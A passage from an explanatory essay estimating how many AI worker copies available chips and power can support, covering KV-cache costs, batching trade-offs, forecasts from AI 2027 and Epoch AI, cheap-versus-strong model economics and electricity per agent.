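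Instances in a batch can't share a KV cache. Each has its own, and the chip has to read all of it to write each of that instance's tokens. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, which takes up 244 GB. With 100,000 tokens of context, each instance's cache is 36 GB, so the caches of seven instances are together larger than the model. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache would cost about $6 per million tokens written, and a larger batch wouldn't lower that cost.

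Newer designs compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 360 kilobytes for Mistral Large 2. Its method takes more arithmetic, but that is worthwhile when the processors would otherwise be idle.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

The idealised 72-chip rack described earlier comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the world's inference capacity. It runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. The rack's Nvidia GB200 chips together perform 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and read 576 terabytes (TB) per second from memory. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

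The time the rack needs for a batch has four main parts:

- **Arithmetic for reading.** Reading 8,000 tokens at 64 billion FLOP each takes 0.7 milliseconds. Relating the tokens to one another brings this to about 1 millisecond per request.
- **Loading parameters for writing.** Loading 500 GB takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack does this 1,000 times, for a total of 868 milliseconds, however many requests share the batch.
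- **Reading caches for writing.** Each request's cache averages about 280 megabytes, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per request over the 1,000 tokens.
- **Arithmetic for writing.** This takes 0.3 or 0.5 milliseconds per request. Epoch AI derives the lower figure but uses the higher one in its total.

The rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time. While it waits for the data it needs to write one batch's answers, its processors can start reading the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. A batch therefore takes as long as the slower of the two kinds of work. With the higher figure for writing, arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per request, while moving data takes 869 milliseconds per batch plus 0.5 milliseconds per request. The two times are equal when a batch has about 870 requests.

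| Requests at once | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 869 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 3,369 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,869 | 33 | 667,000 |

Going from one request to 870 raises the rack's output 580-fold and slows each copy by only a third. Beyond that, doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each, so total output stays the same. If the lower figure for writing is right, the turning point is about 1,090 requests and the maximum output is about 770,000 tokens per second.

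Real racks are slower than this. In the 111 benchmark runs that Epoch AI used to adjust its model, memory reached 30% of its rated speed and processors reached 65%. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spent communicating with each other. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. Each writing step took another 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second if it wrote one token per step.

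Many systems get around this limit with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times once reading is included. It helps only when processors have spare capacity, because checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than writing one.

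With speculative decoding and the adjustments from the benchmarks, a rack's estimated output is 400,000 tokens per second, down from 610,000 or 640,000 (the article gives both). The turning point of 870 comes from the unadjusted model. The fixed delay tends to raise it, because a larger batch spreads the delay over more requests. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, since even the highest-output benchmark runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

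### How much text each copy works with

Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, counting a newer version with GB300 chips. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table shows how many tokens per second Epoch AI estimates the racks could write with Kimi K2.6, and how many copies that would support at 10 tokens per second each. The last column shows what the simple formula would give if the racks ran at their full 4-bit speed and each token, read or written, took 2 FLOP per active parameter.

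| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens per second | Copies according to the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion | 7.3 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million | 2.5 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million | 510 million |

The simple formula gives a result about four times too high for the shortest prompts and ten times too high for the longest. Correcting it would take a utilisation of 27% in the first row but 10% in the last. Anyone who measures utilisation on short chats and applies it to agents working with long documents will therefore count too many workers.

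The number of copies falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom row, although the prompts are only 16 times as long. The arithmetic for relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much of this arithmetic.

These figures describe copies that write 10 tokens per second, but Epoch AI assumed that users would want at least 35. At 35 tokens per second, the racks could run about 570 million copies with the shortest prompts instead of 2 billion, and the total amount of work would be the same.

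The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. There the model reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it writes, but an agent reads most of its context once and then keeps it in the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark, replays 393 recordings of real programming sessions on different chips. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. More than 95% of the input can come from the cache, so the model has to process at most about 4,400 new tokens, or 11 for each one it writes, which is close to the ratio in the top row.

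The cache still has to be stored, though. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, 88,000 tokens take up about 3.1 GB. After storing the parameters, the 48,000 racks have about 770,000 TB of memory left, enough for 250 million sessions of that size. Memory bandwidth gives a similar limit. At 30% of their rated bandwidth, the racks could read enough cache to generate 2.7 billion tokens per second, which is 270 million sessions at 10 tokens per second. So for programming agents, about 250 million copies seems more realistic than 50 million or 2 billion.

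Speculative decoding would relax the bandwidth limit, because the chips read the cache once for several tokens. It wouldn't free up GPU memory, but moving the caches of waiting sessions out of that memory does.

The benchmark shows that a server with more memory for caches can run more agents. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on a server with eight B300 chips, which had room for 43 million tokens of cache. A server with eight B200s had room for 22 million and ran 196 sessions. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but the space left for caches roughly doubles because DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB on either server at 4 bits each. That is over half of the B200 server's memory and about a third of the B300 server's.

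Operators also have to send each request to the chips that hold its cache. In a test with another model, MiniMax M3, requests often went to the wrong part of a server, and the server found only 29% of the input in its cache when 96% was possible. It then had to reread sessions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens from the beginning.

### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, considers how a leading company might trade copies against speed when it runs AI researchers. In its 2027 scenario, the company has its own inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second, which is closer to a whole rack of GB200s than to a present-day chip. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB, and each copy works with 20,000 tokens of context on average.

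With 1,000 such chips, the forecast compares two extremes:

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing one set of parameters | 440 | 10 |
| Data read for each step of writing | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 20 million | 1.35 million |

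In the slow arrangement, each chip reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches for every step and completes 45 steps a second. In the fast one, ten chips split the parameters and a few small caches, so they finish each step much sooner. Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many copies, so total output falls about 15-fold. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, the company gives up the work of nearly 2 million people to run 1,000 copies as fast as possible.

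AI 2027 expects the company to choose something in between. In early 2027 it would use the equivalent of 4,000 of these chips to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, or about 20 times human thinking speed. The same method gives this speed if four chips share one set of parameters and run 300 copies between them. They would read 12.5 TB for each step at a combined 2,880 TB per second, which gives 230 steps a second.

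The 4,000 chips would produce 69 million tokens per second in total, compared with 79 million if they ran as many slow copies as they could. The company would make each copy five times as fast and lose only 13% of its total output. The loss is small because each group of chips still runs hundreds of copies each time it loads the parameters. In the extreme case, most of the loss comes from cutting the batch to ten.

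The forecast's figures for the cache don't agree. The model dimensions it gives imply about 250 GB per copy at 4-bit precision, but its calculation uses 25 GB. At 250 GB, the slow arrangement would have 44,000 copies instead of 440,000. Current designs suggest that even 25 GB may be too high an estimate. Kimi K2.6 would need only 0.7 GB for the same context, though it is a much smaller model.

The forecast also ignores the limit on how fast each chip can do arithmetic. In the slow arrangement, each chip generates 19,800 tokens per second, which takes 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s with a 10-trillion-parameter model. That is four times the chip's projected 16-bit speed. Running at 4-bit precision might make the chip fast enough, but only at full utilisation and with no capacity left for reading prompts. The plan for 300,000 copies needs almost as much computation, so there would probably be fewer copies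 or they would run more slowly.

AI 2027's detailed table forecasts 600,000 copies at the end of 2027, each running at 430 tokens per second, using a model a fifth of the size. The million copies at 50 times human speed mentioned earlier come from its summary and would do about twice as much work as the copies in the table.

### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt derived a general rule that a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 2, eight copies become one that is four times as fast, and total output halves. If k is 5, 125 copies become one that is 25 times as fast, and total output falls to a fifth.

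The rule comes from the way chips share the work. Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplication by large matrices, and an operator can cut each matrix into square blocks and give every chip one block. If the operator halves the sides of the blocks and the size of the batch, each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic to do and a quarter of the data to move. Moving data becomes the bottleneck, so the chip finishes in a quarter of the time. But it takes four times as many chips to hold all the blocks, and together they serve half as many requests at a time.

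By this rule, a 30-fold increase in speed should cut total output by a factor of 5.5, but output differs by a factor of 15 between AI 2027's extremes. Output falls more in the forecast because it spreads the model over only ten chips, to limit communication delays between them. Following the rule would take 30 times as many chips for each set of parameters as the slow arrangement uses.

Those delays are the rule's main weakness. Steinhardt left them out of the formula but expected them to matter eventually, at 1 or 2 microseconds for each multiplication. He estimated that a cluster of A100s could run a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla, which does 160 multiplications in a row, in about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second.

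According to Erdil, companies don't serve their models much faster because delays matter far sooner than the rule suggests. Whenever several chips share a multiplication, they have to combine their results before the next one can start. On Nvidia hardware this takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting each calculation takes about another 4. Both delays occur four times per layer in a typical model. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 layers, they add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, so a model writing one token at a time couldn't exceed about 290 tokens per second even if memory and arithmetic were infinitely fast.

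Adding chips makes the delays longer, because more of them have to exchange results. Each model therefore has a number of chips beyond which adding more slows it down. Erdil estimated these limits for H100s using speculative decoding:

| Model | Maximum tokens per second | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 106 | 460 |

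Near the speed limit, raising the speed of each copy greatly reduces output per chip. In the setup that Erdil considers efficient for GPT-4, 100 chips serve 213 requests at 61 tokens per second each, or 130 tokens per second per chip. At the maximum speed, 460 chips serve a single request at 106 tokens per second. Each copy is 1.7 times as fast, but output per chip is more than 500 times lower. Under Steinhardt's rule, it would fall by only about a quarter. No company would run GPT-4 this way, since it could serve a few more requests with little loss of speed, but the example shows that the rule can't predict speeds close to the limit.

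Larger models also have lower maximum speeds. Erdil found that maximum speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, at least for models that use all their parameters for each token. Google's PaLM models followed this pattern, taking at best 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. If the first human-level AI is 100 times as large as a present-day model, its fastest copies might run at about a tenth of that model's maximum speed on the same chips.

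### Chips built for speed

The limits in the table apply to H100s, and other hardware can go well beyond them. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, with the memory on the same silicon. According to AI 2027's figures, one wafer has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but about half the memory, at 44 GB.

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering some customers a fast version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on this hardware. It writes up to 750 tokens per second, according to Cerebras's announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). The standard version writes about 53, according to *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, so the fast version is up to 14 times as fast. If a person works at 10 tokens per second, each copy of the fast version runs at up to 75 times human speed.

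Completing a whole task doesn't speed up as much as writing tokens does. 机器之心 reports that the fast version completed tasks 5.6 times as fast on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks. We would expect a gap of that size if about 12% of the original time went on something other than writing tokens.

The wafers' small memory limits how many copies they can run. The parameters of a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would fill 11 wafers and part of a twelfth. If each session used a cache like Kimi's and had room for 112,000 tokens, the average in the SemiAnalysis tests, each additional wafer could hold about 11 sessions. Each B200 in those tests ran about 24 while also storing its share of the parameters. AI 2027 puts the cost of owning a wafer at $2 million to $3 million, compared with $50,000 for a B200. Each copy on wafers could therefore cost around 100 times as much as one on B200s, for 14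 times the speed. This comparison is rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol's design may differ a lot from Kimi's.

Operators can run more copies at a given speed by using different chips to read prompts and write answers. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which AMD's GPUs read the prompts and Cerebras's wafers write the answers. It produces five times as many tokens per megawatt as before at the same speed. Reading prompts mostly needs arithmetic, which GPUs supply more cheaply, so operators can reserve the wafers for writing, which needs their bandwidth. Cerebras also says its new system, the CS-4, delivers up to ten times the output per watt of its predecessor. Improvements like these allow more copies at a given speed, so the trade-off will keep changing.

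### Which would a company choose?

Today's customers seem willing to give up a lot of output for speed. To explain the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token about eight times as much if it arrives twice as fast. Many of those customers were probably people waiting for an answer.

An AI worker could run more slowly if nobody is waiting for its output. Quilici and colleagues suggest that the settings with the highest output and longest delays suit very long-running agents. A company that wanted to process a million insurance claims overnight would get the most done by running slow copies in large batches.

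In research, later steps often depend on earlier ones. AI 2027 predicts that companies will shift towards faster copies for this work in 2028, as adding more copies brings diminishing gains. A company could also divide its chips, using most to run large batches and a few to run fast copies for the steps that delay the rest of the work.

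## Do many copies of a cheap model do more work than a few of a strong one?

A company can also change how many copies it runs by choosing a different model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists prices per million output tokens of $50 for GPT-6 Astra, $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. If prices are roughly proportional to computing costs, the chips that run one copy of Astra could run 100 copies of Luna at the same speed. Estimates of the number of AI workers can therefore differ a hundredfold for the same number of chips, depending on which model is used.

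### Bigger models, fewer copies

The same chips can run only a tenth as many copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. Under this "Chinchilla rule", a training run 100 times as large calls for a model about ten times as large, so each chip can run about a tenth as many copies. An older rule recommended making the model 5.5 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute, so the same 100-fold increase would have left only about a thirtieth as many copies per chip. Larger training runs also use many more chips, so they still support more copies in total, as in Davidson's estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6.

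A larger model isn't always stronger. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of computation as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, so switching from Gopher meant a user could run four times as many copies, each more capable. The choice between more copies and more capable ones only becomes difficult once developers have made improvements like this.

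### Buying ability with extra computation

A company can get better results from a small model by using more computation on each task. The model can reason for longer, make several attempts, or work with other copies. All of these use chips that could have run more workers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task at its highest reasoning setting and $1.42 at its lowest. One task at the highest setting therefore cost more than four at the lowest. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised Astra's overall score only from 55 to 57 but roughly doubled the time per task.

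The value of repeated attempts depends on why the model fails. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 20% per attempt, at least one of four attempts would succeed 59% of the time. But a model that solves 20% of a set of tasks may solve the same fifth every time and never solve the rest, so more attempts would not help.

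Real results lie between these extremes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine models programming jobs that required them to keep building on their own code. Each model attempted every job four times. The third column below shows how many jobs each model would have solved at least once if all the jobs had been equally hard for it.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Expected after four attempts | Actual result after four attempts |
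|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 55.9% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 34.7% | 27.5% |

Gemini was the least reliable of the three but gained the most from repeated attempts. With four attempts, it solved more jobs than Fable did, although Fable was nearly twice as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

The gains from repeated attempts can level off quickly. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt brought the total to 17, but a third added only one more.

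A cheaper model can sometimes catch up with a stronger one over repeated attempts. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on repairing 250 software security flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on a single attempt was 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's, but after four attempts it had repaired 184 flaws at least once, compared with Astra's 182. Combining different models helped more. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each repaired between 193 and 198 flaws, but together they repaired 226. Part of that gain comes from having 12 attempts instead of four, but the models also had different strengths, which extra copies of a single model would lack.

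### Someone has to find the right answer

These totals count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. An employer who gets four different answers still has to work out which is right, and picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how well AI can choose among a model's attempts at a task. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempted each of 500 software tasks eight times. AI critics judged whether each solution looked correct, and AI comparators chose between the remaining solutions in pairs. Neither the critics nor the comparators could see the tests that decided the final score.

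| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, with AI choosing the answer | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, with a perfect choice every time | 79.0% |

The critics and comparators achieved most of the possible gain. In 89% of the tasks the system still got wrong, none of the eight attempts was correct, so better checking couldn't have helped. But seven extra attempts at each of 500 tasks solved only 47 more tasks, or one for every 74 extra attempts, before counting the computation used for judging. If the company had other work waiting, it would have finished far more by using those attempts on new tasks.

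In this small team, some instances propose answers and others judge them. Counting every instance as a worker would make the workforce look more than eight times as large, although the team completed only 14% more tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked in a much larger team. The extra instances were worthwhile there because a single correct proof was so valuable and a computer could check it.

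Many attempts by a small model can beat one attempt by a larger model if a checker can reliably pick out a correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had the same training compute and the same computing budget for answers. A model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts on that budget, while one with 901 million could make one. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the small model found a correct answer 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the large one. Small models trained on extra data also did better on the other seven sets of tasks. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the paper counted any correct answer among the attempts as a success. The results therefore assume a perfect checker, which most employers don't have.

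### The cost of a successful task

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task (about 94 cents instead of $6.24). The same spending could therefore pay for six to seven times as many tasks. But models with the same overall score can differ in ability at particular jobs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on a separate coding index, partly because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

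To see when a cheaper model is better value, suppose it costs 90 cents per attempt and a stronger one costs $6, the same price ratio as between Sol and Astra. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. The success rates below are invented.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on an easy task | 80% | 95% |
| Cost per success | $1.13 | $6.32 |
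| Cost per success if checking each attempt costs $5 | $7.38 | $11.58 |
| Chance of success on a hard task | 5% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $18 | $12 |
| Cost per success if checking each attempt costs $5 | $118 | $22 |

If checking is free, the cheap model is better value whenever its success rate is more than 15% of the strong model's. Its success rate is well above that threshold on the easy tasks but below it on the hard ones. The strong model compares better as checking gets more expensive, because it produces fewer failures to check. If each check cost more than about $26, the strong model would be cheaper even for the easy tasks.

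If each task would take a person an hour, checking the AI's work is free, and the company can spend $6 million an hour on AI, the cheap model does the work of 5.3 million people on easy tasks and 330,000 on hard ones. The strong model does the work of 950,000 people on easy tasks and 500,000 on hard ones. The number of workers each model is equivalent to, and which model is equivalent to more, therefore depends on how hard the tasks are.

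The meaning of the $18 figure also depends on how the cheap model's successes are spread across tasks. If the model has a 5% chance at every hard task, a company can retry any task until it succeeds. If the model always succeeds at one task in 20 and never at the others, the company can still get successes for $18 each by trying many different tasks, but retrying won't finish a particular job that the model always fails.

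Strong models are often better value on long jobs because errors accumulate. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of steps right, a cheap one gets 80% right at 15% of the price, and a single mistake ruins the job. On a ten-step job, the strong model succeeds 35% of the time and the cheap one 11%, so the cheap one is still better value. On a 30-step job, the strong model is better value because it succeeds 34 times as often. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of whole jobs. If an employer can check each step and have the model redo only the failed ones, the cheap model's disadvantage nearly disappears.

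### Fix the ability, then count

An author who doesn't specify what a worker must be able to do can get almost any number by choosing a smaller model. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, but Luna cost about 80% less per task. Switching from Sol to Luna would make the workforce look five times as large for the same money, but the scores don't show how many of the extra workers could do the job.

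It makes more sense to set a standard first, such as completing 80% of the day-long tasks in a particular profession, and then find the combination of model, reasoning time, attempts and checking that meets it with the least computing power. That amount is what one worker needs. Comparisons between years also have to use the same standard, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

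Most companies would probably use a mixture of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as its model for everyday work. One way to count a mixed workforce is to divide the budget by the average cost of an hour of the whole job. Suppose 90% of a job's hours go on the easy tasks in the example and 10% on the hard ones. Giving each task to whichever model does it more cheaply costs $2.21 per hour of human work, so $6 million an hour supports 2.7 million workers. Using the strong model for everything would support only 870,000. In the mixed workforce, more than half of the spending goes on the hard tasks.

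This assumes the company knows in advance which tasks are hard. If it doesn't, it can give every task to the cheap model once and pass the failures to the strong one. An easy task then costs about $2.16 and a hard one about $12.30, if checking is free and the strong model does as well on those failures as on other tasks.

### When every task has its own running cost

*GATE* applies the same idea to the whole economy. It orders all tasks from easiest to hardest and sets a separate figure for the computing power one AI worker needs to do each. The number of workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by that figure. By default, the figure rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

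The table shows how many workers *GATE*'s starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year could support if all of it went to one kind of task.

| Task | FLOP per worker-year | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.8 × 10^17 | 56 billion |
| Halfway | 3.2 × 10^19 | 320 million |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 5.6 × 10^21 | 1.8 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 10,000 |

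At the start of the simulation, in 2025, AI can do only about the easiest tenth of tasks, so the lower rows apply only once developers have trained much better models. The simulation also assumes by default that a model trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires will need 100 times as much computation to do it. The largest training shortfall that extra computation can make up for is about 300-fold, which takes 100,000 times the normal amount. Beyond that, AI can't do the task, however many chips a company uses.

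Both ends of the compute range are rough guesses. The low end comes from programs that recognise printed characters, at about a million FLOP per character and 20 characters a second. The high end is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, raised about 30-fold because evolution has made brains efficient. *GATE* also assumes that the newest models do every task, and describes this simplification as unlikely to matter much. But it greatly changes a count of workers, because GPT-5 needs at least 100 billion FLOP per token. Only small, specialised programs could supply the trillions of workers in the top row.

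The simplification matters less for economic output, because *GATE* assumes that tasks depend on one another. In one of its examples, giving a third of tasks an unlimited supply of labour multiplies total output by only 2.25. Trillions of character readers would soon run out of useful work, but a few million workers able to do the hardest tasks could still raise output a lot.

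## How much electricity does one AI worker use?

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Its share of the server and network equipment brings this to around 1,500 watts, the figure Epoch AI uses in a worked example, and cooling typically adds 10% to 30%. One H100 in a data centre needs about as much power as the bodies of 17 to 20 people.

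Newer chips do more computation per watt. Dividing OpenAI's disclosed power capacity by Epoch AI's estimates of its chip count gives 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023, 1.6 a year later and 1.1 at the end of 2025. Epoch worked out the number of chips from the power capacity, so these figures aren't independent measurements. Still, based on them, 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts seems a reasonable range for 2025.

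The simplest approach is to assume that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, for which Carlsmith's best guess is 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's inference chips did useful work at about a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed in 2025. At that rate, matching one brain would have taken about four H100-equivalents, which would draw 4.6 to 6.2 kilowatts, or 230 to 310 times as much power as the brain. The power needed would be around 50 watts if the brain's computing power is only 10^13 FLOP/s, and around half a megawatt if it is 10^17 FLOP/s.

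### Energy per hour of work

The energy an AI uses for each hour of human work it completes is a better basis for comparing AI workers than power alone, because power doesn't account for how long they take. Suppose one agent draws 50 watts and finishes a task in four hours, while another draws 300 watts and finishes the same task in half an hour. The first draws less power but uses more energy, 200 watt-hours compared with 150.

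One AI worker would use roughly 75 to 105 watts, averaged over the whole day. Epoch AI didn't calculate this figure, but it follows from its estimate of 7 million digital workers. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference would need 530 to 720 megawatts at 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, and that power is divided among the 7 million workers. The chips run all day while each worker does eight hours of work, so an hour of work takes about 230 to 310 watt-hours.

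A person's body uses 2,400 watt-hours a day, which is 300 for each hour of an eight-hour working day. The two figures are close only by chance. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 400,000 workers, who would each need 1,300 to 1,800 watts, to 300 million, who would each need only about 2 watts. The true power per worker could be about 18 times higher or 43 times lower than the central estimate, even before allowing for uncertainty about the chips' power. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the chips always draw their full power.

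Milkweed's estimate of half an H100-hour per hour of expert work implies 550 to 750 watt-hours, nearly two and a half times as much.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI worker. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a worker that averages 75 to 105 watts uses about $45 to $65 of electricity a year, while its share of the chips would cost about $1,200 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add little to a company's costs, but the company can't run chips without a power supply for them. Quilici and colleagues describe power as a critical constraint on data centres for this reason, and say the leading developers have much less trouble finding money than finding power.

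### Agents per megawatt

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a direct test of how many agents a given amount of power can support. The benchmark replays real programming sessions of up to 200 turns, in which agents fixed problems in public software projects. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, and the longest have about 131,000. The median reply is about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* results page.

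The launch version of the test doubled the number of simulated agents until the system became too slow, then searched for the largest number the system could sustain. It did this for target speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. At least three-quarters of requests had to reach the target speed. In addition, 95% of replies had to start within 10 seconds at the slowest setting and within three seconds at the fastest.

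All the launch results used DeepSeek V4 Pro. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives figures for 20 tokens per second, while NVIDIA gives figures for 30 because its account of the benchmark lists speeds of 30, 100 and 300.

The last two rows of the table come from a different benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which the industry consortium MLCommons published in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports the benchmark's results for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The result for Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after the GB300, is provisional.

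| Model | Chip | Tokens per second for each agent | Agents per megawatt | Watts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 20 | 91,507 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD MI355X | 20 | 3,551 | 282 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 30 | 61,400 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 30 | 2,600 | 385 |
| Kimi K3 | Vera Rubin | 50 | 10,150 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 | 56 | 800 | 1,250 |

In both GB300 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, total output is about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt, so making each agent 50% faster reduced the number of agents by a third. If total output stayed the same at higher speeds, a megawatt would support about 30,000 agents at 60 tokens per second and 10,000 at 180. The real numbers are probably lower, because total output falls as each agent approaches its maximum speed.

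These results understate how much power agents need, because Artificial Analysis measured only the AI processors and their memory, not CPUs, networking or cooling. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the server and network equipment alone roughly double that. If the same were true of the GB300, an agent at 30 tokens per second would need about 33 watts instead of 16, and a megawatt supplied to the building would support about 30,000 agents. The MLPerf figures cover the whole system, so they need less correction.

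The gaps between chips also depend on who set up the software. Artificial Analysis says NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while its own staff prepared those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X. It thinks the latter two chips may have more room for improvement, and expects AMD's results to improve soon. The 24-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 therefore reflects some difference in tuning as well as hardware.

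The gap also depends on the model. NVIDIA tested the chips on SemiAnalysis's recordings of programming sessions. It found that the GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many when running Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues note that engineers have put little work into running Kimi K3 on the H200's generation of chips.

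Changing the model and the test can affect an agent's power use even more than changing the chip. An agent on a GB300 needs 16 watts in the DeepSeek test and 1,250 in the Kimi K3 test. Kimi K3 is a larger model, its agents write nearly twice as fast, and the power figure covers more equipment. The sessions are also longer, with the median context in the MLPerf recordings growing from about 30,000 tokens at the first reply to about 200,000 by the 300th. As a result, each GB300 served only one agent at a time, compared with 57.5 in the DeepSeek test. An "agents per megawatt" figure given without the model, speed and session length could be off by a factor of almost 80 on identical chips.

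GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on METR's tasks. An agent that wrote 20 tokens per second without pausing would produce 72,000 an hour, so it would need 1.4 to 14 hours to do the same work. At 11 watts, it would use 15 to 150 watt-hours, or perhaps 30 to 300 after doubling to include the other equipment. The top of this range is close to Epoch's estimate of 230 to 310 watt-hours. Newer chips should need less energy than OpenAI's did in 2025, but DeepSeek V4 Pro might need more tokens than GPT-5 for the same work.

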